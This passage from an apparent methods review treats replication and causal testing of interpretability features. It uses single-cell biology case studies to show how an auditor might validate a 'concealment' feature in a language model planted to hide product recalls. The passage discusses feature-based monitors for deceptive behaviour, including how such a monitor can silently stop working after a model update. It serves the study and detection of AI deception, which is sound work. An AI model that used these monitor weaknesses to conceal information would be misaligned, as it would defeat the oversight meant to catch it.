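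Broad cell types were easy to recognise. In eight datasets with 13,928 cells, the AUROC for telling neurons from other cells averaged 0.80 across many sets of genes, and even randomly chosen sets did better than chance. Separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons was harder, with an average of 0.69, but using the most variable genes raised it to 0.99.

Crow and colleagues then examined interneurons, the inhibitory neurons of the cortex. Two earlier studies had clustered them into 16 and 23 subtypes, and a third dataset contained six that biologists had identified by other means, such as shape and electrical behaviour. The researchers accepted a match if two subtypes were each other's best match or had an AUROC of at least 0.95. Of the 45 subtypes, 24 had a counterpart in another study, forming 11 replicated subtypes. The other 21 may still be real, because the studies divided the cells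 at different levels of detail. For example, nearly all of one study's subtypes with the marker *Pvalb* had AUROCs above 0.9 for a single broader type in another.

An auditor can use the same design for the concealment candidate by keeping the feature unchanged, obtaining concealing and honest replies from a second team, and calculating the AUROC on those replies alone. A similar AUROC doesn't show that a threshold chosen on the first set of replies will work on the second. Suppose the feature's activity averages 6 in concealing replies and 2 in honest ones in the first set, but 12 and 8 in the second. The AUROC may be just as high in both sets, but a threshold of 5 chosen on the first would flag most of the honest replies in the second.

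Crow and colleagues warn that an unreasonable comparison group gives misleading results, and that the most similar group is usually the most appropriate. Concealing replies would be easy to separate from recipes, so an AUROC of 0.99 on that comparison would be almost no evidence for the concept. Open refusals and honest statements of ignorance are much better comparisons. Random genes also succeeded, which suggests checking whether random directions drawn to match the distribution of the activations transfer nearly as well as the candidate.

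Crow and colleagues call their estimates optimistic because most of the clusters were originally derived from gene activity. Two laboratories can agree perfectly because both made the same mistake with the same kind of data.

### How many datasets it takes

Fischer and Gillis (2021), in *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?*, asked how many datasets researchers need before they can trust a marker gene. They used seven mouse brain datasets, with 482,712 cells and 85 types of neuron, to check how often a gene that seemed more active in a cell type in one dataset was less active in that type in another.

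With one dataset, a gene had to be more than four times as active in its cell type as in the comparison cells to keep this error below 5%. With two datasets, a factor of two was enough, and with three, a factor of 1.5. A gene that was more active in five datasets was almost always more active in the other two, even when the difference was small. About the top 10 genes were reliable markers with one dataset, and the top 1,000 were with six. The extra data helped most with small clusters and weakly active genes, and a concealment feature may well be both rare and weak.

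One of the clusters had many apparent markers but replicated poorly, and all its markers turned out to be stress genes, probably activated by the extraction procedure. Another had no strong markers but appeared independently in every dataset. A striking result in one dataset can therefore be less reliable than a modest one that replicates across several.

Fischer and Gillis also found that a single cutoff for the activity of a cell type's markers worked in most datasets but failed in some with unusually low or high sequencing depth. Dividing that activity by the total activity of the markers for all cell types made the best cutoffs much more consistent across datasets. An auditor might similarly divide the candidate's activity by the total activity of a fixed set of features, but would have to test this on new data.

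The number five comes from related datasets on one region of the mouse brain, and nobody has done the equivalent study for features, so it is not a rule for AI models. But it is a good reason not to treat one successful repeat as conclusive, especially for a weak effect.

### The cell that came back without its disease

T cells and B cells are the two main kinds of cell in the adaptive immune system, and each normally has its own kind of receptor. *A Public BCR Present in a Unique Dual-Receptor-Expressing Lymphocyte* (Ahmed, Omidian and colleagues, 2019) described a cell with both, called a dual expresser, and linked it to type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. The paper reported that one clone, a group of cells with the same B-cell receptor, dominated the dual expressers in patients. Part of that receptor strongly stimulated T cells that react to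 insulin.

Japp, Meng and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat this in *TCR+/BCR+ dual-expressing cells and their associated public BCR clonotype are not enriched*. They found dual expressers by flow cytometry, which identifies cells by attaching fluorescent antibodies to them, but the cells were no more common in people with diabetes than in healthy people. They also couldn't find the reported clone, or any similar one, in either group.

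The original team replied that Japp and colleagues had not always followed its methods, and that when they had, their two sites got conflicting results. It also said that Japp and colleagues' data contained similar clones, and that they had not shown their sorted cells were pure. Japp and colleagues say they used an identical flow cytometry test. Later that year, *Detection, sorting, and immortalization of dual expresser lymphocytes* (Ahmed, Ananth and colleagues, 2021) provided a step-by-step protocol. If it had been published with the original finding, the two teams would have had less to argue about.

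A third group also found no link between the frequency of the cells and diabetes. But Bhattacharjee, Tresoldi and colleagues (2021), in *Despite no evidence of a T1D-specific clonotype*, found that T cells from 10 of 19 patients responded to the receptor fragment, compared with 1 of 7 people without diabetes. They say this confirms the original T-cell result. The responses seem real, because the team retested the receptors of the responding cells. The difference between people with and without diabetes is less certain, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for these numbers.

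| Claim in the original study | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Cells with both receptors exist | Japp and colleagues detected them |
| They are more common in type 1 diabetes | Neither of the other groups found this |
| One clone dominates them in patients | Japp and colleagues did not find it, and the original team disputes their analysis |
| A fragment of the clone's receptor stimulates patients' T cells | Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw the response, but the comparison with healthy people was small |

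The question of whether the finding replicated therefore has no single answer here. Even the first row needs some caution, because two cells stuck together (a doublet) can also carry both receptors. In *Insights From Single Cell RNA Sequencing Into the Immunology*, a review of such studies, Hanna, Tatovic and colleagues (2021) call the work controversial and mention doublets as a general problem in both flow cytometry and sequencing.

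A finding about concealment includes separate claims about whether a feature exists, how often it is active and what it does. A second team might find a matching feature in another model, but find that it is active just as often in honest replies, or that removing it changes nothing. The auditor should list the three claims separately before anyone tries to repeat the finding. Otherwise, confirming the easiest claim can make the other two seem better supported than they are.

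### One donor, one model

The original dual-expresser study sequenced 34 of the cells, all from one patient, according to its public data record, *GSE129112*. Sequencing 34,000 cells from the same patient would have described that person better but provided almost no information about other patients. Cells from one person share genes, a medical history and a blood sample. Treating them as if they came from separate people is called pseudoreplication.

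In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) compared 14 methods for finding genes that differ between two conditions, using 18 datasets in which ordinary sequencing of the same kind of cells provided reference answers. The six best methods all used pseudobulk, which adds up the counts from each animal's or person's cells and then compares the totals. The researchers also divided simulated subjects into two groups at random, so that there were no real differences to find, but a method that compared individual cells still found hundreds. Adding subjects reduced the number of false findings, while adding cells increased it.

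Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023), in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*, reanalysed the first single-cell RNA-seq study of Alzheimer's disease, which covered 48 people and about 80,000 cells. They found 14,274 genes that differed between patients and controls when they counted each cell separately, but only 26 when they counted each person once. The original team had narrowed its list to 1,031 genes by also requiring support from a patient-level analysis, but Murphy and colleagues found that the number of genes on this list still rose with the number of cells. The cell-level test also kept finding many genes after they randomly shuffled the patient and control labels.

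The correct number may be higher than 26. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) argues that adding up each person's cells is too conservative. It recommends mixed models, which keep the individual cells but account for the person each came from. Both sides agree that cells from one person are not independent.

The same is true of replies from one language model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using such models in psychology, points out that they share the same weights and training history. The loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers test $m$ models with $n$ replies each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two replies from the same model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a correction from survey statistics that divides the total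 number of replies by $1 + \rho(n-1)$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1 + \rho(n-1)}$$

If researchers collect 1,000 replies from each of five models, and replies from the same model have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the 5,000 replies are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many replies from the same models would add less than one to that number, because it can't exceed $m/\rho$, where $m$ is the number of models. Adding five more models would double it. With only one model, researchers can't estimate $\rho$, because they have no other model to compare it with.

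The number of observations an auditor has depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that the right unit of analysis is the model in a study that compares models, and the prompt condition in a study of how one model responds to different prompts. So 400 independent scenarios count as 400 observations if the auditor's claim is only about the audited model, but they are all part of one observation, the model itself, if the claim is about language models in general.

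Even within one model, repeated samples from one prompt belong in the same group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the text generated from them. In one of its measurements, 670 rows of data came from only 52 groups.

Comparisons between models can also seem to contain more independent data than they do. Six models give 30 ordered pairs, but each model appears in ten of them, so one unusual model affects a third of the data. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) moved interpretability tools from one model to another and measured how much of their performance the tools recovered. In one condition, the average was 73%. Treating the pairs as independent gave a 95% interval of 64–81%. Treating the models as the units gave 41–93%, which is the appropriate interval for a claim about new models.

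Even with the right unit of analysis, statistical tests can be unreliable when a study covers few models. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% can give false positives 8–12% of the time, and it cites 50 models as a rough minimum. Most studies of internal features include far fewer, so their claims about models in general need wide margins of error.

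### Ranking the repeats

The table ranks five ways to repeat a finding by how much each changes. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The ranking is a proposal based on the evidence from both fields.

| Repeat | What changes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New text | The scenarios | Luck in the original sample |
| New prompt authors | Wording, topics and writing habits | A feature that follows one team's style |
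| Another team's pipeline | The dictionary, labelling and scoring | A mistake or a favourable choice in the analysis |
| Another training run | The model's random starting weights | An accident of one model |
| Another model family | The architecture, training text and developer | Dependence on one developer's methods |

New text from the same author is the weakest repeat because one person's scenarios tend to resemble one another. New authors should receive the written definition of concealment, but not the original scenarios or the passages that suggested the label. Using new authors takes little work and is probably the most worthwhile of the five repeats for the effort involved, given how much the directions in Noël's experiment depended on wording.

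A second team should start from the claim and build everything else itself, because reusing the first team's code and dictionary would also reproduce their errors. Outside teams often can't do this for the strongest commercial models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that several important measurements come from developers' own reports on models whose weights are not public, which limits independent repetition. In that case, a separate group inside the company could repeat the work from the written plan. This is better than nothing, though the group may share the first team's tools and assumptions.

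Repeating the finding in another training run means retraining the model as well as the dictionary. This is usually far too expensive for a large model, but an auditor may be able to repeat the finetuning. Even a repeat in another company's model isn't fully independent, because different companies train on much of the same web text.

Claye and colleagues provide a biological example near the top of the table. They trained dictionaries for the same cell model on two collections of immune cells, then paired the entries by the similarity of their directions. Some pairs clearly shared a meaning, such as the response to interferon, a signal that warns cells of viruses. In one pair, the two lists of the ten most important genes had no genes in common, but both contained genes for metallothioneins, proteins that bind metals. The cell model had received partly different genes from each collection,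 so someone who compared only the lists would have missed the match. Similarly, two features for concealment can have completely different top passages if the text collections cover different subjects.

Another matching pair was for heat-shock proteins, which cells produce under stress. The match may reflect real biology, but rough handling in both laboratories could also produce it. Repeating a finding can expose an artifact only if whatever caused the artifact is absent from the second team's work.

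### Features that appear in several models

Researchers can't match features between separately trained models by comparing directions, because the models' coordinates don't correspond. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that crosscoders avoid this problem by learning both dictionaries together, while studies of universality (whether different models learn the same things) compare whole representation spaces. Agreement between whole spaces is weak evidence about one rare feature, because that feature could be missing from one space without much effect on the overall similarity.

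For a single candidate, the auditor can run the same texts through both models and look for a feature in the second that is active on the same ones. Since the models may divide words into different tokens, the comparison should use the highest activity per word or per reply. This search, like the one for the original candidate, can find a match by chance, so the match needs a test on new texts. With 400 replies and 131,072 features, the best correlation would be about 0.22 even if no feature were related to the candidate, assuming the correlations behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The auditor can also reduce false matches by borrowing a rule from MetaNeighbor and requiring that the two features be each other's best match. Even then, high similarity can't establish that they have the same function. That requires interventions in both models.

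Recent studies suggest that models share many features, but the numbers are hard to interpret. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used small adapter networks to translate the activations of four models into a common space, then trained one dictionary there with 32,768 entries, 32 of them active at a time. For the same input, the sets of active entries from two models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.59–0.61. This is the number of entries in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so about 24 of the 32 entries were the same. The figures were almost identical for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

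That overlap is impressive, but the adapters had already translated the activations into a common form, so it depends on the quality of the translation as well as the similarity of the models. The paper's two example entries respond to numbers and to nationalities, which are both common in ordinary text, so their success is weak evidence that a rare concealment feature would also match.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* reports a result closer to safety, using a map for refusal built from only 16 prompts. Recovery was at least 89% in about 95% of 500 runs, but only 44% in the worst run. Refusal is probably an easier case than concealment, because developers train many models to refuse in similar ways, whereas concealment has no standard form and developers usually try to prevent it.

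Some results replicate for dictionaries as a whole without supporting any single feature. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) measured the share of a dictionary's working entries that had no detectable causal effect. The shares were roughly 95–98% in models from the Gemma, Llama and Pythia families, agreeing to within three percentage points even though the dictionaries differed in size and design. If that holds more widely, finding a matching entry in a second model is weak evidence that the entry affects what that model does.

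Crosscoders can also mislabel features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared, but for many of them the directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, and for some the directions were opposite. The paper concludes that the method overestimates how much the models share. That may be right, but this evidence is weak because even a truly shared concept could have unrelated directions in the two models if they started from different random weights. A better test would check whether a feature's two directions, each measured separately in its own model, are active on the same new texts.

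### Concepts that should appear in only one model

Sometimes the auditor is looking for a hidden behaviour that other models lack. Developers may have deliberately trained it into the model to see whether auditors can find it, or it may have arisen from unusual training data. If the feature labelled as a planted habit of hiding recalls also appeared in every other model, that would be evidence against the label. A correctly labelled feature is therefore expected not to replicate in other models, but a meaningless feature would also fail to replicate.

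Sibling models can help to tell the two apart. A sibling shares its starting weights and most of its training with the model being audited, but lacks the behaviour in question. It is therefore a negative control, a case where the effect should be absent. The protocol below is a proposal and is not established.

Suppose a developer finetuned a model on 5,000 sales conversations, 500 of which teach it to hide recalls. The auditor compares it with its parent, the model before finetuning, and with a sibling finetuned on the same conversations after someone has rewritten the 500 to disclose the recall. The auditor also repeats the original finetuning with a new random seed, which gives a positive control. Each explanation of the feature predicts a different pattern of activity:

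| Model | Planted concealment | Any sales finetuning | The test text itself | An accident of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | High | High | High | High |
| Parent | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Sibling with honest conversations | Low | High | High | Low |
| Repeat with planted conversations | High | High | High | Low |

The honest sibling separates the planted behaviour from the effects of sales training, which the parent alone can't do. The repeat shows whether the feature depends on one run.

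Finetuning usually changes a model's activations much less than training from new random weights does, so the auditor can often apply the same dictionary to all four models. The auditor should first check that the dictionary reconstructs their activations about equally well, since a feature may seem to vanish just because the dictionary fits the sibling badly. Latent Scaling, which Minder and colleagues used to compare a base model with its chat version, provides a second check directly on the activations. Training a new dictionary on the sibling can show whether the concept is still there in a slightly different direction.

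If each model writes its own replies, the honest sibling will disclose the recall, and the feature may be inactive there only because the words are different. The auditor should also feed identical replies to all the models, so that any difference in activation must come from the weights. But a sibling that reads a concealing reply may represent the concealment without having any tendency to conceal. Most models probably have the general concept, since their training data includes stories about secrets. If the feature is active in the sibling when it reads such a reply but not when it writes its own, training may have planted the use of the concept and not the concept itself.

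Each finetuned model counts as one subject, however many replies it generates. With three planted models and three honest siblings, a meaningless feature would separate the groups perfectly 1 time in 20. With four of each, it would do so 1 time in 70. If only the audited model has the behaviour, the auditor would need 19 siblings to reach 1 in 20, because a meaningless feature is equally likely to be highest in any of the 20 models. Checkpoints from a single training run don't count as separate siblings, since each one develops from the one before.

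Tools for finding differences between models also need a negative control. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder that reserves some entries for model A, some for model B and the rest for both. It rebuilds each model's activations using only that model's own entries and the shared ones. This guarantees that an entry reserved for A plays no part in rebuilding B's activations, which is almost never exactly true in an ordinary crosscoder. B may still have the concept, though, because latent decoupling could put a shared concept in both reserved sets.

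As a simple control, the auditor can give the crosscoder the same model as both A and B. Any concept it then assigns to only one of them is a mistake. The auditor can also compare the parent with the honest sibling to see how many differences ordinary finetuning produces. If the tool reports 40 concepts unique to the audited model and 35 unique to the honest sibling, most of the 40 come from sales training, and the auditor should look first at those with no counterpart among the 35.

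An outside auditor of a commercial model will rarely have any of these siblings. Developers often have the parent and several discarded finetuned versions, so an auditor should ask for access to them early. If the behaviour arose naturally, nobody may know which data caused it, and without that knowledge nobody can build the matching honest sibling. Other finetuned versions of the same parent are the next best choice, but they differ from the audited model in many ways at once.

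### Matching the repeat to the claim

An auditor examining one model doesn't need to show that its features exist in other models. Similarly, a biologist who claims that one patient has an unusual population of cells needs repeated samples and a second laboratory, but doesn't need to find the same cells in another patient. Evidence from other models becomes more necessary as the claim becomes broader.

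| Claim | Repeats it needs |
|---|---|
| In this model, the feature is active when the model conceals a recall | New text, new prompt authors and, if possible, another team's analysis |
| The planted conversations produced the feature | New finetuning runs with and without those conversations |
| The feature can monitor the next version of this model | A fresh test on the next version |
| This method finds concealment features | Several models, including some known not to conceal anything |
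| Language models generally have a feature for concealment | Many models from several families, with each model counted once |

The test in the third row is necessary even though the next version usually has a similar name and design, which may tempt developers to skip it. If the new version was trained from new random weights, the old direction has no meaning in it. If it is a further finetuned version, the direction may still work, but the threshold could have shifted, as it did between Fischer and Gillis's datasets. When a monitor raises no flags after an update, the model may have stopped concealing things or the feature may have stopped working. The auditor can distinguish these only by testing the monitor on known cases of concealment in the new version.

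## Changing the feature and measuring what the model does

A feature can be active whenever a model conceals something, in every dictionary and on every team's text, without contributing to the concealment. It might only respond to the reply having become evasive. To find out, the auditor changes the feature while the model is running and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Biologists do much the same when they switch off a gene or turn it up, and the history of one rare lung cell shows how easily researchers can misread the result.

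### Ablation, steering and patching

In all three methods, the model processes a text up to a chosen layer, the auditor edits the activation there, and the remaining layers run on the edited version. Suppose the activation is $x$, the candidate's direction is $f$, with length 1, and the dictionary gives the candidate a strength of $a$. Ablation subtracts the candidate's contribution:

$$x' = x - af$$

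If subtracting the feature makes the sales assistant mention the heater recall in replies that used to omit it, the feature contributed to the omission on those prompts. The auditor should subtract the feature from the original activation instead of running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction, which introduces errors of its own.

An ablation may not remove exactly the intended concept. In the toy model with French, recipes and apologies, a French recipe has the activation $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the dictionary measures French at half its true strength. Subtracting that half leaves $(0, 0.87)$, which is the activation of a recipe with French at half strength. Another method erases everything along the French direction $f$, using $x' = x - (x \cdot f)f$. This adds French to a recipe that had none, because it changes the activation from $(-0.5, 0.87)$ to the same $(0, 0.87)$.

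Steering adds the direction at a strength $\alpha$, called the dose:

$$x' = x + \alpha f$$

If the assistant starts leaving out recalls that it used to disclose, adding the feature is enough to produce the behaviour in those contexts.

Activation patching copies part of one run into another. The auditor needs two closely matched prompts, one that leads the assistant to conceal the recall and one that leads it to disclose it. The auditor runs the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and position, then runs the second prompt with the saved activation in the same place. Copying the whole activation tests that layer and position. To test the feature alone, the auditor copies only its strength:

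$$x'_{\text{disclose}} = x_{\text{disclose}} + (a_{\text{conceal}} - a_{\text{disclose}})f$$

The usual measure is how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning the recall are 2 in the disclosing run and −2 in the concealing run. If the patch lowers the log-odds in the disclosing run to 1, it has closed a quarter of the gap.

| Method | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
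|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The behaviour partly depends on the feature on these prompts (necessity) | Whether the feature could produce the behaviour elsewhere |
| Steering | Adding the feature can produce the behaviour in these contexts (sufficiency) | Whether the model relies on it when nobody adds it |
| Patching | The feature accounts for part of the difference between two runs | Whether it matters for other pairs of prompts |

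All of these results concern the model's computation, which may differ from what the label suggests. Kendiukhov ablated 50 features of Geneformer, the model of gene activity, and compared the effect on genes that matched each feature's label with the effect on other genes. For the median feature, the effect on matching genes was 2.36 times as large. But his test with real cells showed that the features reflect very little of which genes control which others. Similarly, a "concealment" feature might affect how a model writes about secrets without affecting whether the model itself withholds information.

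### Testing 405 features by removing them

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a study from October 2026, measured how often a feature with a convincing label also passes an ablation test. It distinguishes a descriptive test, which checks the kind of property that suggested the candidate, from a consequence test, which checks something else that should be true if the interpretation is right. Three rates summarise the results:

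- **Null acceptance rate:** the share of null candidates that the descriptive test accepts.
- **Positive acceptance rate:** the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
- **Consequence agreement rate:** among the accepted candidates that are not nulls, the share that the consequence test supports.

An example from physics shows why all three are useful. Researchers often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and accept the simpler description if its variables predict their own future values. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, because zero stays zero. It passed this descriptive test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, though it contained no information about any of them. On simpler systems with known answers, 47 of 72 null candidates passed the same test. When descriptions also had to preserve chosen measurements of the system, all 24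 genuine descriptions passed both tests and none of the null candidates did.

For language models, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with separate text for training, labelling and intervention. The "concept" was simply the next token. A feature was enriched for a token if that token followed the feature's active positions much more often than it appeared in general. They took the 150 most enriched features from each of the four settings, removed each feature's contribution, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. If $\Delta L_C$ is the extra loss where the concept occurs and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the extra loss elsewhere, the specificity score is

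$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if its score was above 1.96 and removing it made predictions of the concept worse. For example, extra losses of 0.30 on the concept and 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, give a score of 2.5. With a standard error of 0.20, the same effect scores 1.25 and fails, so a feature can fail simply because there is too little data. The researchers had first used the ratio of the two losses, which becomes enormous when the loss elsewhere is close to zero, and one feature scored 1,644. Kendiukhov's ratios may have the same weakness, since his highest was 114.5.

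Removing any active feature can disturb a model, so each feature had three controls from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but were enriched for other tokens. Of the 600 selected features, 191 had too few examples of their token in the test text and 4 had no suitable control, which left 405. For 118 of the 191, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared in only one article in the labelling text and never in the test text. The 600 features therefore covered far fewer than 600 separate concepts.

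The ablation test supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the controls, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58 percentage points for the difference. This slightly overstates the difference, because a set of three controls counted as supported only if most of them passed. With one control per feature, the control rate was 2%, about what chance would give at a cutoff of 1.96. Enrichment is clearly useful evidence, but more than half of the features with strong labels failed the test.

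Some of those failures could have come from an insensitive test, so the researchers added positive controls. For each token, they calculated the direction in which a tiny change to the activation would most increase that token's score, then removed that direction. Removing it should have harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions.

| Setting | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
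|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

In the larger model, ablating many of the positive controls did more harm elsewhere than to their own token, so these controls couldn't show whether the test was sensitive. This may be because the calculation describes a tiny change, while ablation makes a large one. The controls were valid in only two of the four settings. In those two, the test detected 90% of the controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If real features were as easy to detect as these controls, correcting for missed effects would raise the 40% to only about 44%. The 90% is probably too high because the researchers used the same score to decide which settings were valid.

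The researchers also switched features on where they were normally inactive. This test supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. At least one of the two tests supported 70%. The 65% is weaker evidence than the 45% from ablation, because the researchers had not planned this test as their main outcome and ran no matched controls for it.

The researchers recorded a plan before the first ablation run with matched controls. That run gave 46% against 7%, and after seeing the result they changed several parts of the method. The difference remained large, so the changes probably didn't create it. Support would fall to 31% if the features with too little data counted as failures. The 45% is not an estimate for safety features in a frontier model, because the models had at most 410 million parameters and a next token is a much simpler concept than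 concealment.

### A similarity score that ignores the mapping

The same study tested claims that a part of one model corresponds to a part of another, which matters to an auditor who finds a supposed match for the candidate in a second model. The researchers fitted a linear map from one Pythia model's activations to another's. They evaluated it by how well it predicted the second model's activations and by linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between models. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations on the same text, with the average of each column subtracted, CKA is

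$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The map doesn't appear in the formula. When the researchers rotated the map at random, it became worse at predicting the second model's activations than simply guessing their average, but the CKA score stayed the same. More data would not have helped, because the score measures the similarity of the two sets of activations and not whether a particular map between them is right.

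An intervention distinguished the genuine maps from the rotated ones. The researchers changed the first model's activation at one position, translated the change through the map, and added it to the second model. The changes in the two models' outputs had a median correlation of 0.80 when the map was genuine and about zero when it was rotated. A rule that accepted any map that did well on either descriptive measure accepted 12 of 20 null candidates, while the intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the genuine map in all four pairs of models. An auditor can use this method only if the two models' outputs are comparable, for example because they share a vocabulary.

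### The airway ionocyte

CFTR is a channel that lets chloride cross a cell's membrane, and mutations in its gene cause cystic fibrosis. In 2018, two groups independently reported a rare airway cell, the pulmonary ionocyte, in which this gene is unusually active. *A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes* (Montoro, Haber and colleagues, 2018) found that ionocytes made up 0.42% of the mouse cells studied but contained 54.4% of the gene's RNA copies. *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium* (Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues, 2018) found the same kind of cell in mice and in cultured human tissue. Later studies confirmed it by sequencing and staining, according to *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* (Dudchenko, Ordovas-Montanes and Bingle, 2023). The cell's existence is therefore well established, but its function has been much harder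 to determine.

Both groups changed the activity of a gene that directs the formation of ionocytes, called *Foxi1* in mice and *FOXI1* in humans. Montoro and colleagues found that mouse tissue without the gene had 87.6% less *Cftr* activity and thicker mucus. The CFTR-like current rose, although it should have fallen sharply if ionocytes supplied most of the working CFTR channels. The team compared this result with mice that have a defective *Cftr* gene, in which other currents compensate for the loss.

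Plasschaert and colleagues increased *FOXI1* in human cultures and got 23 times as many ionocytes. They also got a new type of non-ionocyte cell, possibly because the extra *FOXI1* had switched on other genes. Across seven donors, cultures with more ionocytes had more CFTR current, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers concluded that ionocytes were a major source of CFTR activity, but this analysis compared ionocytes only with ciliated cells. Okuda and colleagues, in an abstract reprinted by Physician's Weekly, later reported that chloride secretion in human cultures correlated with the number of secretory cells, not ionocytes. *Mucins and CFTR*, a 2022 review, describes another study in which disrupting *FOXI1* in human cells did not reduce CFTR-driven secretion.

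In *Transgenic ferret models define pulmonary ionocyte diversity and function*, Yuan, Gasser and colleagues (2023) studied ferrets, which develop a lung disease like that of people with cystic fibrosis. Removing *FOXI1* reduced the CFTR chloride current in cultured ferret tissue by 69%. This still didn't isolate the effect of CFTR, because removing *FOXI1* removes the whole ionocyte. The researchers therefore deleted the *CFTR* gene only in cells that use *FOXI1*. The ionocytes then took up much less of a test ion, and living ferrets cleared mucus from their airways more slowly than before the deletion.

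In *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia*, Lei, Traore and colleagues (2023) found that human ionocytes absorb liquid from the airway surface, although they had expected to confirm that the cells secrete it. Adding ionocytes increased absorption, and reducing their number decreased it. In tissue from people with cystic fibrosis, who lack working CFTR, changing the number of ionocytes made almost no difference. This is a good design because the effect reversed when the intervention did and almost disappeared when the proposed mechanism was missing.

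Lei and colleagues also explain why earlier experiments pointed towards secretion. Those experiments commonly held the voltage across the tissue at zero and blocked its sodium channels. Ionocytes can secrete chloride under these conditions, but in normal tissue the voltage drives chloride the other way, so the current was real but didn't show what the cell normally does. Romano Ibarra, Lei and colleagues later found, in *IL-13 induces loss of CFTR in ionocytes* (2024), that adding ionocytes reduced the build-up of liquid caused by an inflammatory signal. This agrees with the absorption account, but the two papers share several authors, so it is not an independent replication.

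The human and ferret results still partly conflict. Both teams found that tissue with fewer ionocytes absorbed liquid more slowly, but Lei and colleagues then measured more liquid on the surface, while Yuan and colleagues measured 40% less after 24 hours. The species or the experimental conditions may explain the difference.

An auditor could easily make the original mistake with a feature. A dictionary entry may account for half of the activity that separates concealing from honest replies without causing half of the concealment. Ionocytes held about half of the *Cftr* RNA in mice, but removing them increased the current in mice, reduced it in ferrets, and revealed a different function in human tissue.

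### Four ways to get a misleading result

**Any large change to a model's activations can change its behaviour.** If the auditor steers the sales assistant so hard that it produces nonsense, the reply won't mention the recall, and a careless scoring rule will count that as concealment. The study of null controls had a similar problem in an early version of its test between models. That version replaced the activations at every position with one average activation from another text, which pushed both models towards the same common words. A meaningless control then scored 0.70, while the genuine map scored only 0.39. Changing one position by a smaller amount removed most of this shared response, and even the weakest genuine map then scored well above every null control.

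**The edited activation may be one the model never produces.** Later layers learned to process ordinary activations, and their response to others may reveal little about normal behaviour. Kendiukhov also ran his ablation test on scGPT, but he had not kept the original gene activity values and entered 1.0 for every gene. The median specificity ratio was 0.98, which means no preference for the genes in the labels. He attributes this largely to the substitute values, so the test gives little reason to conclude that scGPT's features have no specific effects. The auditor can check how unusual an edited activation is with the Mahalanobis distance

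$$d(x') = \sqrt{(x' - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x' - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. A change counts for more in directions where activations normally vary little. If $d$ is larger than for 99% of ordinary activations at similar positions, the auditor should reduce the dose. A normal distance doesn't guarantee a natural activation, because the measure can miss unusual combinations of features.

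**Backup pathways can hide a feature's role.** Suppose the assistant conceals a recall whenever either of two features is active, and both are active in every concealing reply. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the concealment. An auditor who tested them only separately would wrongly conclude that both are irrelevant. If concealment required both features, removing either would stop all of it, and the two effects would seem to add up to 200%, so ablation effects don't measure each feature's share of the behaviour. The auditor should ablate the whole family of related entries together as well as one at a time. Backup pathways could also explain some of the 100 features that failed the ablation test but had an effect when switched on, although switching on a feature can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have.

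**Patching can switch on a pathway that was dormant in both runs.** *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this illusion. In a minimal example, the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the model conceals something and −1 when it discloses it, but later layers do not use it. The second controls whether the reply leaves out the recall, but it is 0 in both runs, and some other part of the model causes the difference in behaviour. The activation is therefore $(1, 0)$ in the concealing run and $(-1, 0)$ in the disclosing run.

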